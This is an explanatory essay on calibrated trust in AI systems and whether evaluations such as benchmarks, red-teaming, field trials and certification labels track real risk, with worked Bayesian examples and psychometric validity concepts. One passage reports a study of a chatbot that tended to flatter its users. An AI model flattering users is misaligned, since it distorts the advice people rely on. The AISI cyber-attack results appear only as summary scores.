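# Trust in AI Systems and the Validity of Their Testing

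## What trust in an AI system rests on

Trust in an AI system is willingness to depend on it without being able to check its behaviour fully. A patient whose scan passes through a diagnostic program depends on the program in this way, and so does a minister who must judge whether a new model threatens the country's infrastructure. Neither can work out what the system will do by looking inside it, so they depend on evaluation, which is any organised test or observation used to support a claim about a system. They usually learn the result at second or third hand. Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in AI comes from older research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who had to decide how far to depend on automatic machinery.

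### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag possible bleeding on head scans. No radiologist works at night, so the program's output determines which scans the doctor on call looks at first. The staff doubt the program because they have seen it miss cases, and a radiologist rereads every scan in the morning. The hospital relies on the program, because the output changes what the doctors do, but does not trust it. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is the degree to which a system deserves to be depended on for a stated use. The program's trustworthiness depends on how often it misses a bleed, whatever the staff think of it. The program may be excellent, and the misses they remember may be unrepresentative.

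*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on factors such as workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a party one may be unable to monitor. On either definition, how much people trust a system may not match how much they rely on it.

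The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), includes one speaker's argument that a system may perform so well that leaders choose to field it "even in the absence of full trust". The study committee recommends a definition of trustworthiness by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids undesirable behaviour, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. By this definition, a program is less trustworthy in a hospital where doctors habitually misread it than in one that has trained its staff.

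### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, which means relying on automation where it cannot do the job. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of their benefit.

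A person can trust AI systems about the right amount on average and still trust individual systems too much or too little. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, a doctor might use two programs, one right in 95 cases out of 100 and the other in 70, and be about 80 per cent confident in each. Her trust is roughly correct on average, but it doesn't help her decide which program to overrule.

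Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. If the scan program works well on adults but poorly on infants, a doctor with high functional specificity trusts it on adults and doubts it on infants. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when the hospital installs a new scanner whose images the program handles poorly, and recovers once someone fixes the problem.

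People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily careless. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

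### Warranted trust and where it comes from

Two users can trust a system to the same, correct degree for different reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted when something else does. The paper's example is a program with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges the program by its interface will often be right. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, that user's trust would stay the same. One way to measure warranted trust is therefore to record how much people trust the system, degrade it or replace it with one that is always right, and record their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Unwarranted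 trust can turn out fine if the system happens to be good, but it gives the user no protection when the system is poor.

Jacovi and Miller also hold that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract might be to give correct answers, or to treat people of different races equally. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones and becomes wary after every upgrade. A single score for his trust in the word processor could not express these differences.

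Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding the reasoning sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluating the system's behaviour, as a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. To have intrinsic trust, a person must understand the system's real reasoning and already have an idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. If the task calls for expert knowledge, a layperson can't gain intrinsic trust even from a decision tree small enough to print on a page, because he has nothing to compare its reasoning with.

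Most people are therefore left with extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and Miller describe as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". It requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy test, meaning one that a system can pass only if it can keep the contract. Whether a test meets that standard is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Lee and See's division overlaps with this one. They distinguish trust based on a system's performance, its process, and its purpose, meaning what its designers built it for. They also cite research suggesting that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile. If so, people who know an AI system only through its test results may trust it much more or much less after one new result.

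In medicine, the two sources of trust seem to matter at different stages. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), argues that clinicians first engage with a tool because its outputs fit the way they reason, while the decision to deploy it depends on evidence that it performs reliably across patient groups. He proposes how a hospital might organise such evidence, using a prototype for screening mental health patients as his worked example, but does not show that hospitals already do so.

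The causal definition of warranted trust is hard to apply when trust passes through other people. If a user trusts a model because she trusts its developer, Jacovi and Miller class this as trust between people, and they consider the question of whether it is warranted ill-defined on their account. Yet much trust works this way. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. We can still ask a version of the causal question, which is whether the people who vouch for a system would have said something different if it had been more dangerous. The answer depends on the kind of evaluation they had and on what happened to the result afterwards.

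### The main kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare systems on equal terms. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system break its rules or do harm. In a field trial, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects field trials to show what content people encounter, how often interactions help or harm them, and which people are helped or harmed. After release, people monitor the system in daily use for errors, misuse and changes in performance. These cases are real, but the people monitoring the system cannot choose them, so a rare but important situation may not turn up for a long time.

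These methods can disagree about the same system. For a pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe, five organisations submitted seven applications. The testers used fixed prompts (close in spirit to a benchmark), red-teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

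| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television plots without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each row covers a different application and task, so scores can be compared only within a row. A buyer who saw only the fixed-prompt scores would have thought the travel and television applications less risky than the field test suggested, and the meal planner more than twice as risky. The data are thin, with only three fixed prompts for television and eight for meal planning. The red-teaming and field scores also include testers' questionnaire answers, which the fixed-prompt scores do not, so part of the disagreement may come from how NIST built the scores.

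### From the test to the public

Testers, users and policymakers want different things from a test. According to the National Academies committee, testers set the conditions for releasing a system to the field. Users care less about controlled tests than about whether the system works under operational conditions and what happens if it degrades. Policymakers want to know its boundary conditions, failure modes and possible consequences. A case from April 2026 shows what can happen when all three groups rely on the same evaluation.

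The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested a new model from the US company Anthropic and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI could see where the model stalled and how its progress grew with the computation it used. But AISI said it could not establish how the model would fare against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

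Anthropic had the model and its own test results, and could decide whether to release it. It wrote in its system card, a developer's report on a model's properties and tests, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work and said the findings would also inform later releases. A developer can run further tests and learn from its partners' use, but outsiders can do little to check how it weighed the evidence, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

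On 15 April, two ministers warned British business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin quotes the letter as saying that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI's evaluation had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI's post gives some support to both descriptions, since it reports continued improvement on isolated exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Ministers and regulators can question AISI's staff, but a business owner who remembers only "substantially" or "incrementally" cannot tell from that word that the model succeeded three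 times in ten or that the test had no defenders.

A buyer is in a better position if it can test the system on its own cases. Under Kelly's scheme, the vendor of a medical tool produces the performance figures, and the health system's governance staff and clinical safety officer verify them every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. This lets a hospital check whether the vendor's figures hold for its own patients, though a small hospital may have too few patients in some groups to tell. Some buyers will instead depend on certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements.

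Newspaper readers have less evidence to judge by. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* kept AISI's main caveat in the headline. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* attributed the word “unprecedented” to the institute, whose post does not contain it. Quinn, on the news site Digit, wrote that it was still unclear whether the model posed the threat its developer claimed. Readers can compare these articles with AISI's post, but they have no way to check whether the post describes the model accurately.

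The April result was also soon out of date. About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

### Deployment risk and the two kinds of error

Deployment is the use of a system on real tasks by real users, inside or outside the company that built it. Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from that use, given who uses the system, how often and with what safeguards. A test score alone does not measure this risk. Mythos Preview would have had the same score on AISI's simulated network whether Anthropic gave it to a few partners or to everyone, but giving it to everyone would have let far more people misuse it and so made the risk much higher.

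False reassurance is a test result that makes a system look safer than it is, and a false alarm is one that makes it look more dangerous. AISI's evaluation could have led to both. In April the model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial control systems. It had become stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. A plant operator might still have been reassured by the result. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, although that does not show what the April version could have done in a better test. The success on the corporate network could raise a false alarm at a company with strong defences, which might read it as proof that the model could break in. AISI had expressly left that question open.

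False reassurance encourages overtrust. The hospital stops rereading its scans in the morning, and bleeds that the program missed go untreated for longer. A false alarm encourages undertrust, and the hospital shelves a program that would have brought urgent scans to a doctor sooner. The harm from a false alarm is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients the program would have helped. How much a result should change the hospital's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is from a safe system than from a dangerous one.

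## Why calibrated trust needs valid tests

A hospital can reread its scans and find out how often its program misses a bleed. Most people who use AI systems, or whose lives those systems affect, cannot run any such check. The argument that public trust depends on good testing starts from their position:

1. The public cannot inspect AI systems, so it depends on evidence that others report.
2. Reports and labels change how much people trust a system, whether or not the tests behind them track risk.
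3. Trust is calibrated only if it rises and falls with the actual risk.
4. Calibrated public trust therefore needs tests that track risk.

Without good tests, public trust in an AI system will match the system's risk only by luck, unless something else connects the two. Even with good tests, trust may be poorly calibrated, because people may never hear of a result or may misread it.

### What people know and what they ask for

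Many people do not feel able to judge AI for themselves. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, partly funded by the accountancy firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Half reported limited knowledge of AI, and 61 per cent had no training in it. More training would only partly help. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) point out that laypeople often lack access to a system's technical information and the expertise to understand it, so they depend on auditors and regulators who have both.

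In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Fifty-six per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

They are much surer that they want independent review. In the same poll, 89 per cent supported it for the most powerful systems before deployment. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72 per cent of American adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48 per cent wanted the government to run them and 37 per cent wanted each company to.

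Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether each of eight kinds of assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system, and on average 83 per cent agreed that it would. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, at 86 per cent, and independent third-party assurance came last, at 74 per cent. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the average rose from 72 per cent in 2022 to 80 per cent in 2024. These are people's predictions about themselves, so researchers have to show people a label to find out whether it changes their trust.

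### What happens when people see a label

Scharowski and colleagues did this with 302 Swiss adults whose ages and genders matched the census. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced an existing Swiss label for digital services and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

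The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (for instance, keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed that the criteria left out how often the AI is right, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Median trust in the diagnostic AI still rose. This may be reasonable, because a company that takes care over security may take care over accuracy too. But the label tells patients very little about the risk of a wrong diagnosis, even if that is what they fear.

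All 302 participants saw the label, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups in three experiments. In the first, 128 people read about a program that screens job applications. Those who saw a label rated the program's competence about 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised the rating by about 2.1 points and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.6. The researchers recruited volunteers for both experiments through social media and direct messages, and many were students.

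The third experiment used 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The label had a smaller effect here: the labelled system averaged 5.06 for competence and the unlabelled one 4.27. The researchers told the comparison group that its system had not received a label, so part of the gap may reflect suspicion of the unlabelled system. Everyone then rated the same second system, which had no label. People who had just seen a labelled system gave it 3.92, while the comparison group gave it 4.21. The label on one system lowered trust in another. If a good system lacks a label because its maker is small or the certifier is slow, people may trust it too little.

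None of these systems existed, so the labelled and unlabelled versions could not differ in quality. The difference in trust came entirely from the label and the few sentences explaining it.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. The preregistered study *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust in AI unchanged, raising it only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. One possible explanation is that a label's effect depends on how trustworthy the system already seems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a tipping point above which a label adds nothing. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gives another version of this theory, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes. The two versions differ on what a label does for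 a system that people strongly distrust.

A warning can also change what people say about a system without much changing what they do. In an experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A warning about the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth attention. The warnings had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, which in Lee and See's terms is reliance rather than trust.

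The claim that labels change trust whether or not they reflect risk therefore needs some qualification, because labels change trust in some settings but not others, and who issues them matters. Nothing in these experiments tied the effect to the system's quality, but none of them tested what happens when people use a labelled system for months and see it fail. Researchers could test this by making a labelled system worse, as Jacovi and Miller propose, and checking whether trust falls.

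### How far a pass should move trust

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 new systems, of which 100 are dangerous. It cannot tell which, so before any test each system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The regulator's test passes 99 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. That makes 891 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones with a pass. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a system with a pass is dangerous:

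(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.020 ÷ 0.911 ≈ 2.2 per cent

If the test instead passes 90 per cent of dangerous systems, 90 of them pass along with the same 891 safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous after passing is then 90 in 981, or about 9.2 per cent, so a pass gives the regulator almost no information.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass indicates that a system is safe. A safe system is 0.99 ÷ 0.20 = 4.95 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the first test, but only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 times as likely to pass the second. Before testing, the odds are 9 to 1 that a system is safe. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives about 45 to 1 after a pass on the first test and about 10 to 1 after a pass on the second. If the ratio is exactly 1, a pass should not change anyone's opinion of whether the system is safe.

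A test can also be too harsh. One test in the table catches as many dangerous systems as the first but fails 30 per cent of safe ones.

| Test | Safe systems that pass (of 900) | Dangerous systems that pass (of 100) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 891 | 20 | 2.2% | 90% |
| Lenient | 891 | 90 | 9.2% | 53% |
| Harsh | 630 | 20 | 3.1% | 23% |

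A pass on the harsh test is nearly as reassuring as a pass on the strong one. But 270 of the 350 systems that fail the harsh test are safe, so a public that treated every failure as proof of danger would be wrong about three times in four. A pass on the lenient test gives little reassurance, but a system that fails it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Moving the pass mark to reduce false reassurance usually increases false alarms, and vice versa.

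Newspaper readers learn that a system passed, but not which test it took. If they mistake the lenient test for the strong one, they will expect about 22 of the 981 approved systems to be dangerous, when 90 are. They also need to know roughly how common dangerous systems are. A system that passes the strong test has a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous if one system in 100 was dangerous before testing, and about a 17 per cent chance if half were.

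Someone who knows that the test is lenient could ignore the passes and treat each system as about 9 per cent likely to be dangerous. She would be right on average without a valid test, but her trust would have no resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because she would trust the 90 dangerous systems exactly as much as the 891 safe ones. Knowing how weak a test is protects people from overtrust, but they need a better test to learn which systems deserve more trust than others.

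These pass rates are invented for the example, and real ones can be hard to get. To measure how often dangerous systems pass, a tester needs systems already known to be dangerous, and there are few such examples for tests that look for hidden aims in a model.

### Drugs, cars and aircraft

People take pills and board aircraft without inspecting either. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that testing made these products safer "because it tracked real-world risks". Drug companies test in stages, so that an early failure harms as few patients as possible. Aircraft engineers test designs in simulation before anyone flies in them.

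Testing before release does not catch everything, and these industries keep looking for problems afterwards. Some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and a US database of reported side effects helped reveal the link. Regulators added a warning, and the recommended dosing changed for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports can also improve later tests. After a US database of medical device failures showed that some devices worked worse for patients of some races, new guidance recommended better representation in trials before release.

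People had to work out what to measure in car safety. The industry first blamed crashes on drivers, and the remedies were lessons, licences and laws against drink-driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention turned to crashworthiness, meaning how well a car protects people in a crash. In Europe the term later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Even a perfectly accurate test of driving skill could not have helped a buyer judge whether the steering column would injure him.

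Weidinger and colleagues cite a US government estimate that 613,501 lives were saved on the roads between 1960 and 2012. The period starts six years before the US passed its main vehicle safety law, so the law cannot account for all the lives saved. The campaigner Ralph Nader gave much of the credit to enforcement, because the road safety agency measured cars regularly and its work led manufacturers to recall millions of defective vehicles and tyres. The consequences manufacturers faced for a bad result may have mattered as much as the quality of the measurement.

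The history of product testing is better evidence about safety than about trust. Weidinger and colleagues write that people's trust in everyday products "has been hard-earned", but they do not show how public trust changed as testing improved. They also warn that the comparison can mislead, because people who see AI systems in wide use may assume that someone has tested them as thoroughly as a drug or a car. So far, nobody has. Testing a chatbot that thoroughly is difficult partly because a crash test reproduces a definite event, whereas the same chatbot may write a wedding speech in one conversation and answer a question about chest pain in the next.

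### Other grounds for trust

People often trust without any test result in mind. They may rely on a long record of good service, the knowledge that they can sue if something goes wrong, or faith in an institution. If these grounds are good enough, calibrated trust may not need formal tests.

An honestly kept track record is also a kind of evaluation, and for ordinary errors it may be the best kind. But it exists only after the system has been in use, and a developer can replace the system at any time. For example, a track record of the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested would have been a poor guide to the version AISI tested a month later.

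Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful even if its customers know nothing about the product. It works best when a victim can trace the harm to the system and the developer can afford to pay. It works badly when many small errors spread the harm across many people, or when a disaster costs more than the company is worth. A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits has to find out how dangerous its product is, and an insurer has to know before it can set a premium. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to want valid tests, though they may prefer to keep the results private.

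The evidence that people rely on institutions is fairly strong. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of what predicts trust in AI, belief that current safeguards are adequate, together with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks. All the answers come from one survey at one time, so the model cannot show that confidence in institutions causes trust in AI. People who feel warmly about technology may give favourable answers to every question.

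The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she held that people need information they can check to decide who deserves their trust. She also sharply criticized the targets and performance indicators that governments had imposed on schools and hospitals, because they led professionals to serve the indicator at the expense of the work. Her position supports the demand that trust should follow trustworthiness, but it counts against assuming that more testing must help. An institution that deserves public trust has to know which systems are dangerous, and it can't find that out from an indicator that developers learn to satisfy.

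### Whether public attitudes follow evidence at all

The survey by Gillespie and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. In emerging economies 57 per cent of people trusted AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies, although popular tools such as ChatGPT are much the same everywhere. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since people use the tools for different purposes and have different alternatives. The answers about regulation are harder to defend. Across all countries, 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate to make AI safe, while 83 per cent were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have thought existing laws were adequate without knowing of any in their own country.

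Calibrated trust is trust in a particular system for a particular use. Better tests can inform it even if they do little to change general attitudes to AI, which may depend mostly on income, nationality and mood. A person who likes AI in general may still want to know whether a particular program reads scans well. The people who choose systems for others, such as hospital managers and ministers, are also more likely to see test results and to have to justify acting on them. An invalid test misleads the people who use its results, even if the wider public ignores them.

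A related objection is that a competent regulator matters more than a calibrated public. If a regulator grounded nearly every unsafe aircraft, passengers could trust all flights equally and be about right without reading a test report. For most people most of the time, relying on such a regulator is probably better than learning to interpret evaluations, and many Americans seem to agree. Verasight found that 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk.

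Then the regulator, rather than the public, needs the tests. A regulator that approved every system that passed the lenient test would admit 90 of the 100 dangerous systems, and the public's uniform trust would be misplaced. One that relied on the harsh test would keep 270 safe systems from the people they could have helped. A regulator's mistakes also affect everyone at once, whereas individual buyers make different mistakes. So the objection changes who most needs calibrated trust but doesn't remove the need for valid tests. The public still has to judge whether the regulator deserves its confidence, and one sensible way is to ask how often approved systems turn out to be dangerous.

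### Ranking systems and measuring their risk

A test can rank AI systems correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how dangerous they are. Suppose three programs give harmful advice in one of every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 conversations, respectively. A test with overly easy questions finds harmful advice only a hundredth as often. A buyer who has already decided to get one of the three will still choose the safest. But a minister deciding whether to allow any of them will expect the worst program to give harmful advice in 100 of every million conversations, when the real number is 10,000. If testers instead use only the most hostile questions they can devise, they may rank the programs correctly but find harmful advice far more often than ordinary users would, and the minister may ban a program that does more good than harm.

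Trust based on either test would change with the risk but still be too high or too low for every system. On Lee and See's graph, it would lie to one side of the diagonal. Requiring trust to change with risk is therefore enough for choosing between systems, but deciding whether to deploy one at all also requires a test that gets the size of the risk roughly right.

Errors in early tests can sometimes be corrected later. Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing test results from before deployment with what monitoring shows afterwards, and adjusting the early tests to fit. In their example, monitoring might show that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it, so testers would begin to check whether people can read the code as well as whether it runs. The correction comes only after people have used the system, so the original error still affects its first users.

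## Whether a test measures the risk it is used to judge

Validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test, rather than of the test alone. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a driver's score on an eye chart is good evidence of whether she needs glasses but poor evidence of whether she drives safely.

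In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI. They note that professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse it, but that some specialists do not. Denny Borsboom and colleagues, for example, have argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which makes validity a property of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl's view has a practical advantage for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, because she can draw a limited conclusion from a limited test instead of having to accept or reject the test outright.

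### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They also distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can only infer. The number of bleeds a program finds in a set of test scans is a criterion, while how urgently a patient needs treatment is a construct. Suppose a vendor reports that its program found 95 per cent of the bleeds in its test set, and a hospital concludes that the program can tell which patients need treatment most urgently. The hospital is then using a measurement of a criterion to support a claim about a construct.

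| Kind of validity | What the hospital should ask | How its conclusion could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test scans include every kind of case that makes a patient urgent? | The set contains bleeds but no strokes caused by clots |
| Criterion | Do the program's results match an accepted standard or predict a later outcome? | Patients it ranks first turn out to need treatment no sooner than others |
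| Construct | Do the results reflect urgency, or something that resembles it? | The program ranks bleeds by size, but a small fresh bleed can be more urgent than a large old one |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | The hospital's scanner produces noisier images than the vendor's |
| Consequential | What happens once people act on the results? | Doctors stop looking at scans near the bottom of the list |

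A test has concurrent criterion validity if its results agree with an accepted assessment made under the same conditions, and predictive criterion validity if they forecast a later outcome. To show construct validity, testers need evidence that the results capture the parts of the construct (structural validity), agree with other measures of it (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity). The program's ranking would lack discriminant validity if it followed patients' ages as closely as it followed doctors' judgements of urgency.

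*Burying the Lead*, by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, describes a well-known failure of construct validity in American medicine. Developers trained a tool on past health insurance claims to identify patients with high care needs. But a sick person who rarely sees a doctor generates few claims, so the tool did not predict who needed care. It could still have scored very well if its developers had tested it against more claims data.

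Kernahan and colleagues then examined ten published papers on tools that read patient records. Where a tool predicted the wrong thing, its developers had chosen the target based on the data they could get. They justified continuing by citing other goals, and they described what the tool did in vague terms that could hide the problem from a hospital.

### Why a repeatable result can still be wrong

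A test is reliable if repeating it, or having someone else mark it, gives the same result, but that does not make the conclusions drawn from it valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint on ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing a booking. The researchers found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks. They also found that agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks. If a fixed rule does the scoring, an agent that does nothing will get the same 38 per cent on every run.

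Agreement between markers can mislead in the same way, because two judges who both favour fluent answers will agree about a fluent answer that is wrong. Caban also suggests that errors compound across the stages of an evaluation. If the tasks keep 70 per cent of the valid signal, the simulated users 80 per cent and the scoring 75 per cent, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent remains. He presents this as a heuristic rather than a theorem. It is a useful warning, but the percentages are hard to interpret if validity depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

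An unreliable test causes a different problem, because chance can account for much of the result. The first version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the attempts were independent, the standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and 26 to 88 per cent for the later one. These counts alone are weak evidence that the later version was better, although even one success is enough to show that a version could complete the attack.

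### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the problem to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the evidence connect the two? It is a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), based on *Measurement to Meaning*. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be hard for non-experts even with access to Google.

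If a model answers 90 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly, a modest claim is that it would do about as well on new multiple-choice questions of the same kind. This claim is about what the test measured, so the main concerns are content validity and external validity. Salaudeen and colleagues find decent support for the claim. Experts chose the questions, and the gap between experts' and non-experts' scores suggests that answering them takes specialised knowledge. However, some subfields may have too few questions, and the score may not hold in another format.

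A broader claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general. People can measure this, but GPQA did not, so the claim also needs criterion validity. Testers could check whether models with higher GPQA scores also do better on real graduate exams. The comparison with human experts helps a little, but Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the GPQA paper that scores predict later performance.

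The most ambitious claim is that the model reasons like a graduate scientist. Reasoning is a construct, and GPQA may cover only part of it. The paper did not compare GPQA scores with other tests of reasoning, and it is unclear how far a high score reflects reasoning rather than memorised facts. Yet developers make such claims. Stanford HAI, for example, quotes Anthropic's description of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" in its Claude models.

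An employer who hires a physicist with excellent exam results can reasonably expect her to read a graph and notice an absurd answer. Psychologists have studied for over a century how human abilities are related, and Cronbach and Meehl called a map of such relationships a nomological network. One such map links performance on an arithmetic test to working memory, and working memory to general intelligence. Researchers have no established map like this for AI systems, so a score on GPQA, a science benchmark, supports fewer conclusions about a model than the same score would about a person. To use a GPQA score as evidence that a model can diagnose patients, someone would have to show that the benchmark measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses.

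Claims about danger need the same scrutiny. A minister who hears that a model outscores biologists on GPQA might conclude that it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. That could be a false alarm, because multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. A poor score could also be wrongly reassuring, because a model that is weak in most of biology might still supply the one piece of advice an attacker lacks.

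These inferences can have legal effects. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models have more obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, so that a claim about medical triage needs independent replication but one about puzzle games does not. A regulator can use their framework to identify missing evidence, but not to decide how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings of the GPQA claims are subjective.

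### How benchmark makers support their claims

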